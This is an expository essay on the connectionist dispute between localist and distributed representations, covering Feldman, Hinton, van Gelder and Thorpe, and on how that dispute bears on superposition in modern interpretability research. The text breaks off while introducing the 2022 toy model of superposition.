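# Localist and distributed representation in connectionism, and what the dispute says about superposition in neural networks

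## Units, patterns and the course of the dispute

Connectionism is an approach in psychology and artificial intelligence that models thought with networks of simple computing elements, which loosely resemble nerve cells. From the early 1980s to about 2010, connectionists disagreed over how such a network does, or should, represent a thing such as a person, a word or an animal. Some gave each thing its own element, while others represented each thing as a pattern of activity across many elements, with every element taking part in many patterns. A related question came up in 2022 in interpretability research, the study of what trained networks compute. Researchers described networks that represent more features than they have neurons, and called this superposition. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French.

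### Units, weights and weighted sums

A network is made of units, which the modern literature calls neurons. At any moment a unit has one number, its activity, which in the simplest networks is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). Each connection between units has a weight. A positive weight lets one unit excite another, and a negative weight lets it inhibit the other. To find its new activity, a unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as "turn on if the total exceeds a threshold". In *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, Rogers and McClelland (2014) treat this operation as common to all models in their tradition. Learning changes the weights, so they hold the network's long-term knowledge, while the activities hold what it represents right now.

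Units usually come in layers. The input layer receives its values from outside the network, the experimenter reads the output layer, and any layers in between are hidden. The designer normally decides what the input and output units stand for, but nobody decides this for the hidden units in a network that learns its own weights. This is a large part of why the dispute arose.

The activities of a whole layer, written as a list, form its activation vector. Take a layer of three units that stand for "is a bird", "lives in or on water" and "eats meat". A penguin gives the vector (1, 1, 1) and a wolf gives (0, 0, 1). With one axis per unit, each vector is a point in a three-dimensional space. A later unit can read a quantity off this layer by a weighted sum:

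$$s = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + w_3 a_3$$

where the $a$'s are the activities and the $w$'s the weights. With weights 0, 1 and 1, the penguin scores 2, the wolf 1 and a horse 0. A threshold of 1.5 then picks out the meat-eaters of the water, a category that has no unit of its own in the layer. The three weights define a direction in the space, and the sum measures how far an activation vector extends along it.

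A single weighted sum cannot pick out some categories. Suppose a unit should turn on for animals that are birds or live on water, but not both. A pigeon and a manatee must each turn it on, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ must both exceed the threshold $t$. A horse, which scores 0, must leave it off, so $t$ cannot be negative. A swan then scores $w_1 + w_2$, which is more than $t$, and wrongly turns the unit on. This is the "exclusive or" problem. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002), in *Connectionism and the Mind*, recount how Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made such cases the centre of their 1969 critique of networks without hidden layers. One hidden unit can solve the problem if it turns on only for water birds and has a strong negative weight to the output.

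### Eight animals in two codes

The standard definitions come from *Distributed Representations*, a 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart. It calls a representation local (later writers mostly say "localist") if it uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many entities. Spreading an entity over several units is therefore not enough. If a network represents an owl with five units that no other animal uses, the representation isn't distributed, because each of those units represents only the owl.

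Here are eight animals in both codes. The three columns of the distributed code are the bird, water and meat units from above.

| Animal | Localist, eight units | Distributed, three units |
|---|---|---|
| Penguin | 10000000 | 111 |
| Swan | 01000000 | 110 |
| Owl | 00100000 | 101 |
| Pigeon | 00010000 | 100 |
| Seal | 00001000 | 011 |
| Manatee | 00000100 | 010 |
| Wolf | 00000010 | 001 |
| Horse | 00000001 | 000 |

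Three on-off units have 2³ = 8 possible patterns, so the distributed code does with three units what the localist code does with eight. (How far this saving goes, and what it costs, is a longer story.)

If the localist code loses its third unit, it can no longer represent the owl, because an owl leaves every remaining unit off, as if no animal were there. The other seven animals are unaffected. If the distributed code loses its meat unit, it loses no animal completely but can no longer tell penguin from swan, owl from pigeon, seal from manatee or wolf from horse. If all eight animals appear equally often, a reader of the damaged distributed code has to guess within each pair and will be right half the time, while a reader of the damaged localist code will be right at least seven times in eight.

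In this tiny example the distributed code suffers more, although distributed networks are usually said to degrade gracefully under damage. The three-unit code uses every available pattern, whereas Hinton and his colleagues tested a network with many spare patterns. Its middle layer had 20 units, and it learned to map 20 letter strings to 20 arbitrary meanings, each a set of active units in an output layer of 30. After long training it was right 99.9% of the time. When Hinton and his colleagues removed a middle unit, the error rate typically rose a little for several words, and no single word disappeared. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced exactly the meaning of another word. With one unit per word and no spares, losing a unit would have wiped out one word in 20, causing about 500 failures in 10,000 tests. The comparison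 favours the distributed network, but 20 on-off units have about a million possible patterns and the task needed only 20 of them.

Whether a code is localist also depends on the entity in question. The three-unit code is distributed for owls but localist for birds, because one unit stands only for "bird".

The same ambiguity appears in James McClelland's 1981 model of two imaginary gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. It has one unit for each of 27 gang members, connected to units for names and for properties such as age and occupation. The model is therefore localist for people, but it does several things associated with distributed codes. Bechtel and Abrahamsen tested its recall of George by giving it his gang, schooling and marital status but a deliberately wrong age. George still ranked first, tied with Jim, who has identical properties. A person's properties also form a pattern over many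 units, each of which serves many people. Hinton and colleagues conceded that in this model the distinction between localist and distributed representation "almost completely disappears", although each person still has a single unit to which one can attach a name.

### Localization

"Localist" describes a kind of code. Localization is a broader idea, and philosophers of science who study mechanisms have given it a fairly definite meaning. In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen characterize a mechanism by its parts, their operations, and how the parts and operations fit together. In the heart, the chambers contract and relax, and the valves stop blood from flowing backwards. To explain how the heart pumps, one splits the pumping into operations such as these and identifies the part that performs each. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Richardson call the splitting decomposition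 and the assignment of operations to parts localization.

One might divide reading aloud into recognizing letters, identifying the word and producing its sound, and assign each operation to a layer of a network. One might also assign a single content, such as the word "owl", to a single unit. Even if each operation can be assigned to a layer, each word may not have its own unit. Hinton and colleagues accepted the evidence that different brain regions do different jobs, and held that representations are distributed within those regions. In the same chapter, they wrote that nobody can point to where a distributed memory stores a particular item, because each connection helps to store many items. It isn't clear whether they were rejecting localization or describing the scale at which to look for it.

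Silberstein and Chemero argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that decomposition and localization define mechanistic explanation, and that some explanations in neuroscience violate both. If they are right, a system that truly resists localization needs a different kind of explanation, or at least a looser notion of mechanism.

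### Who held what, 1982 to 2023

Network research lost ground to symbolic programs in the 1970s and revived around 1980. Jerome Feldman, a newcomer from artificial intelligence, published *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* with Dana Ballard in 1982. Rogers and McClelland cite this paper for the term "connectionist models". Feldman and Ballard favoured networks in which each unit stands for one concept or one value of one property.

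It is hard to add a new concept to such a network, because the adult brain can't grow a fresh unit with the right wiring and has to find a spare one. Hinton and colleagues calculated that among a million units, each with random connections to ten thousand others, the chance that at least one connects to all six units in a given set is about one in a million. Feldman, like Scott Fahlman before him, had proposed solving this by letting concept units reach one another through several layers of intermediate units, which provide an enormous number of possible pathways. Hinton's group agreed that this works but objected that it ties up several units for every effective connection and wastes most of each unit's wiring.

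Feldman (1986) set out his own view at length in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, a technical report from June of that year. People perform many simple tasks in a few hundred milliseconds, and a neuron needs a few milliseconds to switch, so the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in a row. Feldman concluded that the brain must encode concepts quite directly in its wiring, because there is no time for a general-purpose interpreter to look things up. He then described two extreme ways to do this, neither of which he thought could be right. A "punctate" code gives each concept one neuron, while a "holographic" code represents each concept as a pattern over every unit in the system.

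He argued that the punctate code would need more units than the brain has neurons. The visual system responds to at least six local properties, such as orientation, hue and depth. With ten values each, these make a million combinations, and the eye samples about a million points. One unit for each combination at each point would require 10¹² units, while the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons.

He was less impressed by the popular objection that neurons die every day and would take their concepts with them. He replied that three or five copies of each unit would prevent this, but his estimate of the risk seems too low. He put the daily loss at about one neuron in a million and the lifetime chance of losing two copies of a concept at about one in ten million. At that daily rate, a given neuron has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying within seventy years, so the chance of losing at least two copies out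 of three is closer to one in 500. The chance of losing all three is about one in 60,000, which is low enough for his reply to hold.

Feldman's main objection to the holographic code was cross-talk. If two concepts, such as one's grandmother and the White House, are presented at once, their patterns run together. He drew on David Willshaw's analysis of how many units each concept may activate before the mix-ups become serious. For a network of a million units the limit was about 20, which Feldman noted was suspiciously close to the number his own preferred code would use. In that code a concept activates a small number of units, and units respond to overlapping ranges of things. Such a code is distributed by the two conditions of Hinton and his co-authors. Feldman thought that people had applied "distributed representation" to so many schemes that the term "has lost its usefulness". By the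 middle of 1986 the best-known advocate of dedicated units no longer defended one unit per concept, and the two camps were closer than their labels suggest.

That same year David Rumelhart, McClelland and their collaborators published the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which made distributed patterns central to connectionist psychology. In the chapter on distributed representations, Hinton and his co-authors recommended these patterns partly because they use units efficiently, and presented them as one way to implement semantic networks and other abstract schemes, not as a rival to those schemes. Paul Smolensky went further in 1988. In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*, he hypothesized that the units of a network have meanings finer than the concepts people consciously use.

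Localists later renewed their case. Mike Page published *Connectionist Modelling in Psychology: A Localist Manifesto* in 2000. In 2009 Jeffrey Bowers argued that findings in neuroscience were more compatible with grandmother cells, neurons that stand for one particular person or object, than most psychologists believed. David Plaut and McClelland replied in 2010. Nobody settled the dispute to general satisfaction. In 2014 Rogers and McClelland still listed distributed patterns among the central tenets of their framework. They acknowledged, however, that not everyone who works within it accepts every tenet, and that some of its best-known simulations gave each input word its own unit.

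In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, published *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of small trained networks whose layers represent more features than they have dimensions, along directions that are not all at right angles. Psychologists had argued about which code to build into a model of the mind, or which one the brain uses. The superposition researchers were instead trying to work out the code that training had already produced in a network. Chris Olah, a co-author, compared superposition with the older notion of distributed representation in a 2023 note.

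The comparison raises two questions. The first is whether the old arguments about efficiency, interference, the meaning of single units and the combination of parts are the ones interpretability researchers now have about superposition, or only resemble them. The second is whether advocates of distributed codes thought they had defeated localization or moved it from single units to something larger or something other than a unit.

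## What was meant by a distributed representation

The 1986 definition did not settle what people meant by "distributed". In *What Is the "D" in "PDP"?* (1991), the philosopher Tim van Gelder reviewed the descriptions then in use and found that they referred to several different properties. The standard view of the mind as a kind of computer held that thinking consists of manipulating symbols, and van Gelder wanted to know whether distributed representation was general enough, and different enough from symbols, to support an alternative. He therefore needed a definition that excluded ordinary symbolic computers.

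### Several properties under one name

Van Gelder thought the definition given by Hinton and his co-authors did cover them. A pocket calculator holds a number as a string of bits in a register, a short row of memory cells. Each number is a pattern over many cells, and each cell helps to represent many numbers in the course of a calculation, so the register meets both conditions. He also found the definition too narrow, because it covers only patterns of activity, while connectionists also call the knowledge in a network's weights distributed.

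In the weakest sense, a distributed representation is one that uses more than one unit per item, which van Gelder calls "extended". Spreading an item over several units protects a network against damage only if no single unit is crucial, though people often credit spreading alone with this protection. For example, a computer that stores the number 7 as a row of seven 1s uses more cells than it would in binary, but losing one of them still turns 7 into 6.

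Many authors also wanted each item to have its own pattern over the units. A designer can choose these patterns at random, or make them as different as possible, in which case you can't learn anything about one item's pattern from another's. The designer can also build the patterns from microfeatures, which are properties finer than the items themselves. In one well-known model, the units stand for things such as a sofa, a television, a ceiling or a stove, and each kind of room is a pattern over them. The patterns for a kitchen and a living room therefore share the units for whatever both rooms contain.

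Simon Thorpe, a vision neuroscientist, put the contrast differently in 1995. He wrote that an observer can interpret one unit's activity directly in a local code, but in a distributed code must also know what the other units are doing. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites him for the idea of distributed representation, which it describes as representing concepts by combinations of neuron activations.

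Van Gelder chose superposition as the defining feature of distributed representation. He had already identified it as the essence of distribution in his doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989). In the 1991 chapter, two items are superposed if the same resources represent both. The resources can be units, when several items are patterns over the same group, or weights, when one set of connections holds many associations. Van Gelder accepted that superposition is a matter of degree. Some units may serve every item and others only a few, and whether items count as superposed depends on what one treats as a resource. He still thought the definition excluded most ordinary representations while covering nearly all the standard examples of distribution, including those from brain science and optical holography.

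### Dawson's objection

The psychologist Michael Dawson doubts that distributed representation sets connectionist theories apart from symbolic, or "classical", ones. In *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a textbook section on LibreTexts, he finds each proposed mark of a distributed code in classical theories as well. Mental images belong to classical psychology, yet they are extended, since their defenders take them to occupy a whole area of the cortex. Coarse coding, in which many broadly tuned units jointly fix a value, also has a classical counterpart in the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram.

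He thinks superposition also fails to set distributed representations apart. In one influential connectionist model, most units stand for features, and a concept is a set of features. A feature unit is therefore shared by many concepts, which makes the concepts superposed. But concepts also share nodes in the semantic networks of the late 1960s, which are diagrams of labelled nodes and links. The nodes for "canary" and "robin", for example, might both link to a node for "has wings". Nobody calls these networks distributed, and they are a standard example of symbolic representation.

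The force of this objection depends on how strictly one reads "the same resources". Van Gelder's thesis has a stronger formulation, on which a distributed scheme yields a single state that represents many contents at once. The "has wings" node doesn't satisfy this, because it represents only having wings, even though canaries and robins share it. A network's weights do satisfy it, because the whole set holds every learned association at the same time. On the weaker reading, Dawson is right, and van Gelder can no longer use his own argument against the 1986 definition, because a calculator's register uses the same cells for different numbers and would also count as superposed. The stronger reading excludes the register, which holds only one number at a time, but it also excludes any layer that represents one item at a time, including the three-unit code for eight animals.

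In *Superpositional connectionism*, a reply to a critic, the philosopher Andy Clark gave a different reason for caring about superposition. He argued that connectionism is distinctive because a network creates many distributed representations and stores them on top of one another. He granted that neither distribution nor units finer than everyday concepts are enough to make it distinctive. The effects of superposed storage appear mostly while the network learns, or when it is trained on a further task. Adding a fact about canaries to a semantic network takes only one new link, but adding it to a network with superposed storage changes weights that also store information about other things. This difference is real, but it concerns how a system learns, and two systems could differ in this way while using similar codes at any given moment.

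Van Gelder later became less sure. In an encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, he wrote that it may be a mistake to define distribution by how items map onto resources, and that its essence might be "some other property entirely".

### How "superposition" changed its meaning

Interpretability researchers use "superposition" more narrowly, for a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the features in one of Anthropic's language models, requires these features to be linear, meaning that each has its own direction. The paper counts superposition as a subtype of distributed representation, whereas van Gelder treated it as what makes a representation distributed.

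A code can meet van Gelder's definition without meeting the new one. Take two units, allow negative activities, and let (1, 1) stand for a penguin and (−1, 1) for a wolf. If the layer simply adds up the patterns of whatever is present, then *p* penguins and *q* wolves give the activities

$$a_1 = p - q, \qquad a_2 = p + q$$

Both units serve both animals, so the two animals are superposed in the old sense. But a later unit can recover each number exactly, since $(a_1 + a_2)/2 = p$ and $(a_2 - a_1)/2 = q$. The two features are at right angles in a two-dimensional space, so reading one doesn't interfere with reading the other. The code is equivalent to one unit per animal, rotated by 45 degrees and slightly stretched. The layer has superposition in the 2022 sense only if we add a third animal, such as an owl. Three features can't all be at right angles in two dimensions, so a weighted sum meant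 to detect one animal will also respond partly to another.

The memories stored in a Hopfield network are a second example. Every unit connects to every other, and the network settles into one of its stored patterns. Dawson cites an estimate that N units can store about 0.18N patterns, so a network of 100 units would hold about 18 memories, all superposed in the same weights.

Another meaning, still in use, lies between these two. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, trace it to Smolensky, who in 1990 defined the superpositional representation of "A and B" as the sum of the vectors for A and for B. They tested this on a network trained on images. The sum of its vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball came close to its vector for a picture of both. Ten further examples supported the result, but adding the pictures' raw pixels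 did not work. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) likewise defines superposition as the additive combination of concepts. A layer can add vectors even when it has more dimensions than features, so to match recent usage, Klindt and his colleagues add the condition that some pairs of features must not be at right angles, though they do not require more features than dimensions.

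These definitions disagree even about very small codes:

| What counts as superposition | Two features at right angles in two units | Two features at a slant in two units | Three features in two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items share units (van Gelder) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vectors add up (Smolensky) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vectors add up, and some are not at right angles (Klindt and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |
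| More features than dimensions (*Scaling Monosemanticity*) | No | No | Yes |

It helps to reserve "superposition" for the sense in the last row and to call van Gelder's property "superposed storage". Otherwise "distributed representations involve superposition" is true by definition in the 1991 sense, but in the 2022 sense it means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

### Thorpe's four codes

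In 1989 Thorpe devised four codes for coloured shapes to show what lies between a purely local code and a highly distributed one. Olah's 2023 note reuses these codes. Four colours and four shapes combine to make 16 objects.

- The local code has a unit for each object, such as the green square.
- The semi-local code has a unit for each colour and each shape, so a green square turns on two of its eight units.
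- In the semi-distributed code, several units together stand for a colour. Olah gives A + B for green and D + E for square, which would fit three colour units (A, B, C) and three shape units (D, E, F). One could complete the colours with A + C for red, B + C for black and C alone for white, and treat the shapes in the same way.
- The highly distributed code gives each object one of the 16 patterns that four on-off units can form.

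A later unit that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold turns on for some set of objects, such as everything green. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets, and the codes differ in how many such a unit can pick out when objects are presented one at a time.

| Code | Units | Units on for a green square | Sets a weighted sum can pick out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 1 | 65,536 |
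| Semi-local | 8 | 2 | 6,902 |
| Semi-distributed | 6 | 4 | 6,902 |
| Highly distributed | 4 | 0 to 4, depending on the assignment | 1,882 |

With the local code, a unit can turn on for any set of objects, because each object has its own weight. For example, it can turn on for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. The semi-local code can't represent that set. The weights for black and circle would have to add up to more than the threshold, as would those for white and triangle, so all four would total more than twice the threshold. But the weights for black and triangle, and those for white and circle, would each have to add up to no more than the threshold, so the same four would total at most twice the threshold. The same argument excludes every set that contains two objects but neither of the objects formed by swapping their shapes. The remaining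 6,902 sets include any colour or group of colours, and any shape or group of shapes.

The six-unit code can pick out the same sets. By choosing the weights on A, B and C and adjusting the threshold, a designer can give the four colours any four contributions to the total, as if each had its own unit. The drawback of using two fewer units appears when two colours are present at once. Green and red together turn on A, B and C, and so do green and black, so the layer no longer shows which colours are present. The eight-unit code would still show this, though neither code would show which colour belonged to which shape.

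With four units, whether a weighted sum can pick out a given colour depends on which object gets which pattern. If one assigns the 16 patterns at random, the chance that it can is 88 in 1,820, or about 5%. This agrees with Olah's statement that, in general, it isn't possible to select most colours or shapes from such a code. But a weighted sum of just four units can separate black circles and white triangles from white circles and black triangles if the first two objects happen to have the patterns 1111 and 1110, so Olah's claim that only the local code can do this is a little too strong.

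Olah uses the local code to warn about linear probes. A probe is a weighted sum that a researcher fits to a network's activations to predict some property. A probe for "red" would work perfectly on the local code by giving a weight of 1 to each of the four units for red objects. Yet it seems wrong to say that the code has a feature for red, because only the researcher's probe groups the red circle with the red square.

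### Composition and superposition

Olah argues that the four codes vary in two separate respects, composition and superposition, rather than along a single scale of fewer units and more sharing. In composition, a network represents an object through several features that are present together, such as green and square. The local code uses neither composition nor superposition, and the eight-unit code uses only composition. The six-unit code uses both, since it combines colours with shapes but represents the four colours in three units and the four shapes in another three. The four-unit code uses only superposition, representing 16 whole objects as features in four units.

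With composition, what a later unit learns about green squares can carry over to green circles, because both activate whatever represents green. The well-known word vectors of 2013, in which properties such as gender and plural had their own directions, are distributed in this compositional sense. With superposition alone, learning need not carry over in this way, but a layer can represent far more unrelated items than it has units. Olah argues that a network has to give up some of one benefit to get more of the other, though writers often credit distributed representations with both at once.

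He supports this by counting. A layer of *m* on-off units has $2^m$ possible patterns. If it represents *n* features that can occur in any combination, it needs a different pattern for each of the $2^n$ combinations, and so

$$2^n \le 2^m, \quad \text{which means} \quad n \le m$$

Features that combine freely cannot outnumber the units. If only one item is present at a time, each item needs just one pattern, so a layer of $m$ binary units can hold up to $2^m$ items. The network then needs a nonlinear step, such as a threshold, to read them out.

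Twenty binary units, for example, have 1,048,576 patterns. They can represent 20 features that combine freely, or over a million items that never occur together. If exactly two features are present at a time, each pair needs its own pattern, so the units can represent at most 1,448 features. With three at a time, the limit is 185. These are theoretical maximums, and a simple network might not be able to read such a code. But they show how a layer can mix the two strategies. When most combinations of features never occur, the patterns they would have needed can represent other features. Olah likewise says that superposition becomes possible when features are sparse.

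The division depends on what counts as a feature. If the features are properties, the three-unit animal code represents three freely combining features in three units, which is pure composition. If the features are animals, the same patterns represent eight items that never occur together, which makes the code as dense as Thorpe's four-unit code. Shuffling the patterns among the animals, so that the owl gets the swan's pattern and so on, makes the first description false but leaves the second true. Composition therefore depends on how the patterns relate to what the animals have in common, which a list of patterns alone doesn't show. Someone who doesn't yet know which properties the network uses can't tell a compositional code from a shuffled one just by counting.

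### Polysemantic units without superposition

Researchers often find polysemantic units in trained networks, which respond to several unrelated features. Superposition is one possible explanation, because if a layer has more features than units, some units must serve more than one feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of individual neurons in language models, points out that polysemantic units don't prove superposition, since units can be polysemantic without it in at least three ways.

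The layer may simply be rotated. In the two-unit code for penguins and wolves, both units respond to both animals, although there are only two features and turning the axes by 45 degrees would give each its own unit. Olah mentions rotated codes as a trivial kind of distributed representation and sets them aside, because rotation leaves the geometry unchanged. They are less trivial for someone trying to read the units one at a time. Networks usually apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which gives training a reason to line features up with units, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* calls it surprising that they should fail to line up in such layers. But some calculations favour a mixture. A network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

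$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

with one group of units approximating each square. A unit in the first group will respond when either *x* or *y* is large, and may look polysemantic, though the problem involves only two quantities.

Alternatively, the features may not be directions. Suppose a unit has activity 1 for French text and 2 for German. The languages differ in how strongly they activate the unit, not in direction. Superposition, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* defines it, requires linear features, so it doesn't describe this code.

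Finally, a network might number its items in binary, as a computer numbers its memory addresses. A unit for the third digit would respond to half of all items, which need not have anything in common. There may be no smaller set of meaningful features to find. This is close to Thorpe's four-unit code, which Olah counts as maximal superposition. Someone who requires features to be linear would call it a dense code without superposition. The disagreement is only about the word, but it matters to anyone who hopes that a method for undoing superposition will make every polysemantic unit readable. A rotation can separate the penguin and the wolf, but it cannot give 1,000 features their own axes in a layer of 100 units, and a binary numbering may contain nothing to separate except the items themselves.

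*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* also describes the reverse combination, superposition without distribution, in which one unit might respond to two features that appear on no other unit. The paper adds that even this could be described as a kind of distributed code. It concludes from its experiments that language models do use superposition, at least in their early layers, and that both polysemantic units and distributed features are involved.

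### What Hinton and van Gelder had already distinguished

Olah did not claim that his distinction between composition and superposition was new, and he asked readers to send him earlier work that draws it. Van Gelder's chapter, from 32 years earlier, comes close. It contrasts patterns that a designer picks at random with patterns built out of microfeatures, which is much the same as Olah's contrast between the four-unit code and the eight-unit one. However, van Gelder presented the two as options for a designer, and in that passage he did not say that choosing one leaves less room for the other.

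Hinton and colleagues did describe a conflict between avoiding interference and generalizing. If a network stores its items as orthogonal patterns, the items don't interfere with one another, but nothing the network learns about one carries over to the others. In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Because the patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla overlap, the change in the weights also leads the network to predict that gorillas like onions. For this to work well, they wrote, one part of the pattern should be identical for all apes and another part should distinguish chimpanzees from the rest. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections fall on the connections from the shared part, and the liking for onions stays with the part specific to chimpanzees. This is composition in Olah's sense, with a feature for apes in general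 and further features for each species. When the items are unrelated, the overlap causes harmful transfer between them, which Hinton and colleagues called interference.

Their conflict arises in learning, whereas Olah's is about capacity. Even with fixed weights, a network with *m* on-off units can represent only *m* freely combining features. The 1986 chapter comes closest to this point in its treatment of coarse coding, which works well only if few features are present at once. Both strategies were therefore familiar by 1991, as was a version of the drawback of packing features together, but people kept using one name for both strategies. A defender of distributed codes could then cite the onion example to show that they generalize and the $2^m$ patterns to show that they save units, without asking whether one code could do both.

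## How many features fit into a layer

Twenty on-off units can form over a million patterns, but a pattern is useful only if later units can respond to it correctly. The efficiency arguments of 1986 and 2022 both concern how many things a layer can represent while later units can still detect them using a weighted sum and a threshold. In both arguments, that number depends on sparsity, meaning that few of the things are present at once.

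### Accurate positions from large zones

Suppose a layer has to represent the position of a dot in a square. A localist code divides the square into a grid of cells and gives each cell its own unit. With 100 units, the grid is 10 by 10. Hinton and colleagues measured the accuracy of a code by the number of different patterns the layer goes through as the dot moves a standard distance. A dot that crosses this square from side to side passes through 10 cells, so the accuracy is 10, and doubling it takes four times as many units. In *k* dimensions, accuracy grows only as the *k*th root of the number of units, so a million units would distinguish ten positions along each of six dimensions.

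Separate groups of units for the horizontal and vertical positions would do better, but that code fails when two dots appear together. Hinton and colleagues looked instead at how little work each unit in the grid does. A unit that is on with probability *p* conveys on average

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit if the unit is on half the time. In the grid, each unit is on 1% of the time and conveys about 0.08 bits. Larger, overlapping zones would turn each unit on more often, and Hinton and colleagues called this coarse coding.

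Each of the 100 units can have a circular zone with a randomly placed centre. If the square has sides of length 1 and each zone has a radius *r* of 0.1, a zone is about three times as large as a grid cell. The pattern changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a zone. A straight path meets every zone whose centre lies within *r* of it, and these centres lie in a strip of width 2*r*. A path across the square therefore meets about 20 zones and crosses nearly 40 boundaries, so the same number of units gives nearly four times the accuracy of the grid.

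In *k* dimensions the centres fill a tube around the path. The cross-section of the tube has *k* − 1 dimensions, so its volume is proportional to $r^{k-1}$. With *n* units, the accuracy *a* is then

$$a \propto n\,r^{k-1}$$

Doubling the radius in six dimensions multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵ = 32. In one dimension *r* drops out of the formula, so larger zones don't help. The formula also covers the grid, where cells have to shrink as their number grows. Their width is proportional to $n^{-1/k}$, so the accuracy is proportional to $n^{1/k}$, the *k*th root again. Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* expresses the benefit of larger zones as a saving in units. It replaces a fine grid in the plane with three overlapping arrays of cells three times as wide. Each array needs a ninth as many units as the fine grid, so the three together need a third as many.

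The main limit is that few features can be present at once. Hinton distinguishes accuracy, which is how far a dot must move before the pattern changes, from resolution, which is how close two dots can be while the layer still shows both. Coarse coding improves accuracy but worsens resolution. A rough rule from the 1986 chapter is to make zones about as wide as the spacing between features that are present together. In the example, the layer can detect a movement of roughly 0.03 by a single dot, but two dots should be about 0.2 apart. The layer can tolerate a few closer dots if its units count the dots in their zones. If the features are so dense that the units of a localist code would be on about half the time, coarse coding only makes the representation worse.

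Coarse coding also works only if neighbouring features need similar responses. Nearby dots turn on mostly the same units, so they have mostly the same effect on later units. According to Hinton and colleagues, the right effect of a feature must therefore be the average of the right effects of its neighbours. They thought this was nearly always true in spatial tasks at a fine enough scale. The scale at which it stops being true sets the largest useful zone. They also noticed that representations tend to get coarser as they interact. They suggested that units within a layer should inhibit one another to counteract this, but left the details for further research.

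### A code that a weighted sum cannot read

A later unit may be unable to pick out a set of items even when every item has its own pattern, as with Thorpe's coloured shapes. Hinton and colleagues showed this with a tiny language of eight strings, each made of *w* or *l*, then *i* or *e*, then *g* or *r*. Only *wig* and *leg* are words, so a decision unit should turn on for these two and stay off for *weg*, *lig* and every string that ends in *r*.

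Suppose the layer has a unit for each letter in each position. All eight strings get different patterns, but no choice of weights separates the words from the other strings. Together, *wig* and *leg* use the same letters in the same positions as *weg* and *lig*, so the two pairs always have the same combined score. But the two words need a combined score of more than twice the threshold, while the other two strings need one of at most twice the threshold. A weighted sum can only add up the evidence from each letter, and in this language *w*, *l*, *i* and *e* are not evidence on their own that a string is a word.

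One unit for each word would solve the problem, but Hinton and colleagues pointed out that this isn't necessary. A unit for the pair *wi*, one for the pair *le* and one for *g* are enough. If each has a weight of 1 and the threshold is 1.5, *wig* and *leg* score 2 and every other string scores at most 1. The new code is still distributed, since the *wi* unit is active for both *wig* and *wir*. It has fewer distinct patterns than the first code and loses some information, since *weg* and *lig* now share a pattern, but it is better for this task.

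The number of items a layer can hold depends on what later units have to do with them, so asking about capacity alone is slightly misleading. Hinton and colleagues concluded that the combinations a network will need are hard to specify in advance, and that a learning procedure should find them.

### Unrelated words and meanings

Most short words are harder to represent with a distributed code than positions are, because words with similar spellings have unrelated meanings. If *cat* and *cut* turn on similar sets of units, they should have similar effects, even though a reader needs to distinguish their meanings. Hinton and colleagues chose this case because it seems to favour one unit per word, and they calculated how well a distributed code could handle it.

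In their model, each unit in the middle layer responds to a set of *w* words, such as all four-letter words that start with *he*. Each word turns on *u* of these units. The output units stand for semantic features, and a word's meaning is a set of these features. An active middle unit excites every feature in the meaning of any word in its set. A feature turns on only if every active middle unit excites it.

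All the correct features turn on, because the word that is present belongs to every active set. A wrong feature turns on only if each active set happens to contain some other word with that feature. If a proportion *p* of words have the feature, the probability of this is

$$f=\left[1-(1-p)^{\,w-1}\right]^{u}$$

Each word uses *u* units and each unit serves *w* words, so the layer handles *w*/*u* words per unit. Here are some of the values Hinton and colleagues calculated.

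| Words that have the feature (*p*) | Units on for each word (*u*) | Words in each unit's set (*w*) | Words per unit | Chance of a false feature (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.74% |
| 10% | 10 | 40 | 4 | 85% |
| 1% | 10 | 40 | 4 | 0.0013% |
| 1% | 40 | 160 | 4 | 0.012% |
| 1% | 10 | 160 | 16 | 10% |

Four words per unit produces too many errors to be usable when each feature occurs in one word in ten, but almost none when each occurs in one word in a hundred. In the third row of the table, a thousand of these rarer features would produce about one false feature for every 80 words, and in the fourth row, about one for every 8. Hinton and colleagues thought their estimates were pessimistic, because learning can fine-tune individual weights, and connections among the semantic units can suppress features that don't belong to any familiar meaning.

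The trained network had 20 middle units for 20 words. It showed that a distributed code can carry an arbitrary mapping reliably, but a code with one unit per word would also have needed only 20. The argument that a distributed code needs fewer units therefore rests on the calculation, which assumes that the network reads one word at a time.

### The toy model of 2022

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied what happens when many unrelated features can be present together. They generated artificial data in which each of *n* features has the value 0 with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. A network squeezes the *n* values into a layer of *m* dimensions, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to recover them:

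$$h=Wx, \qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx+b)$$

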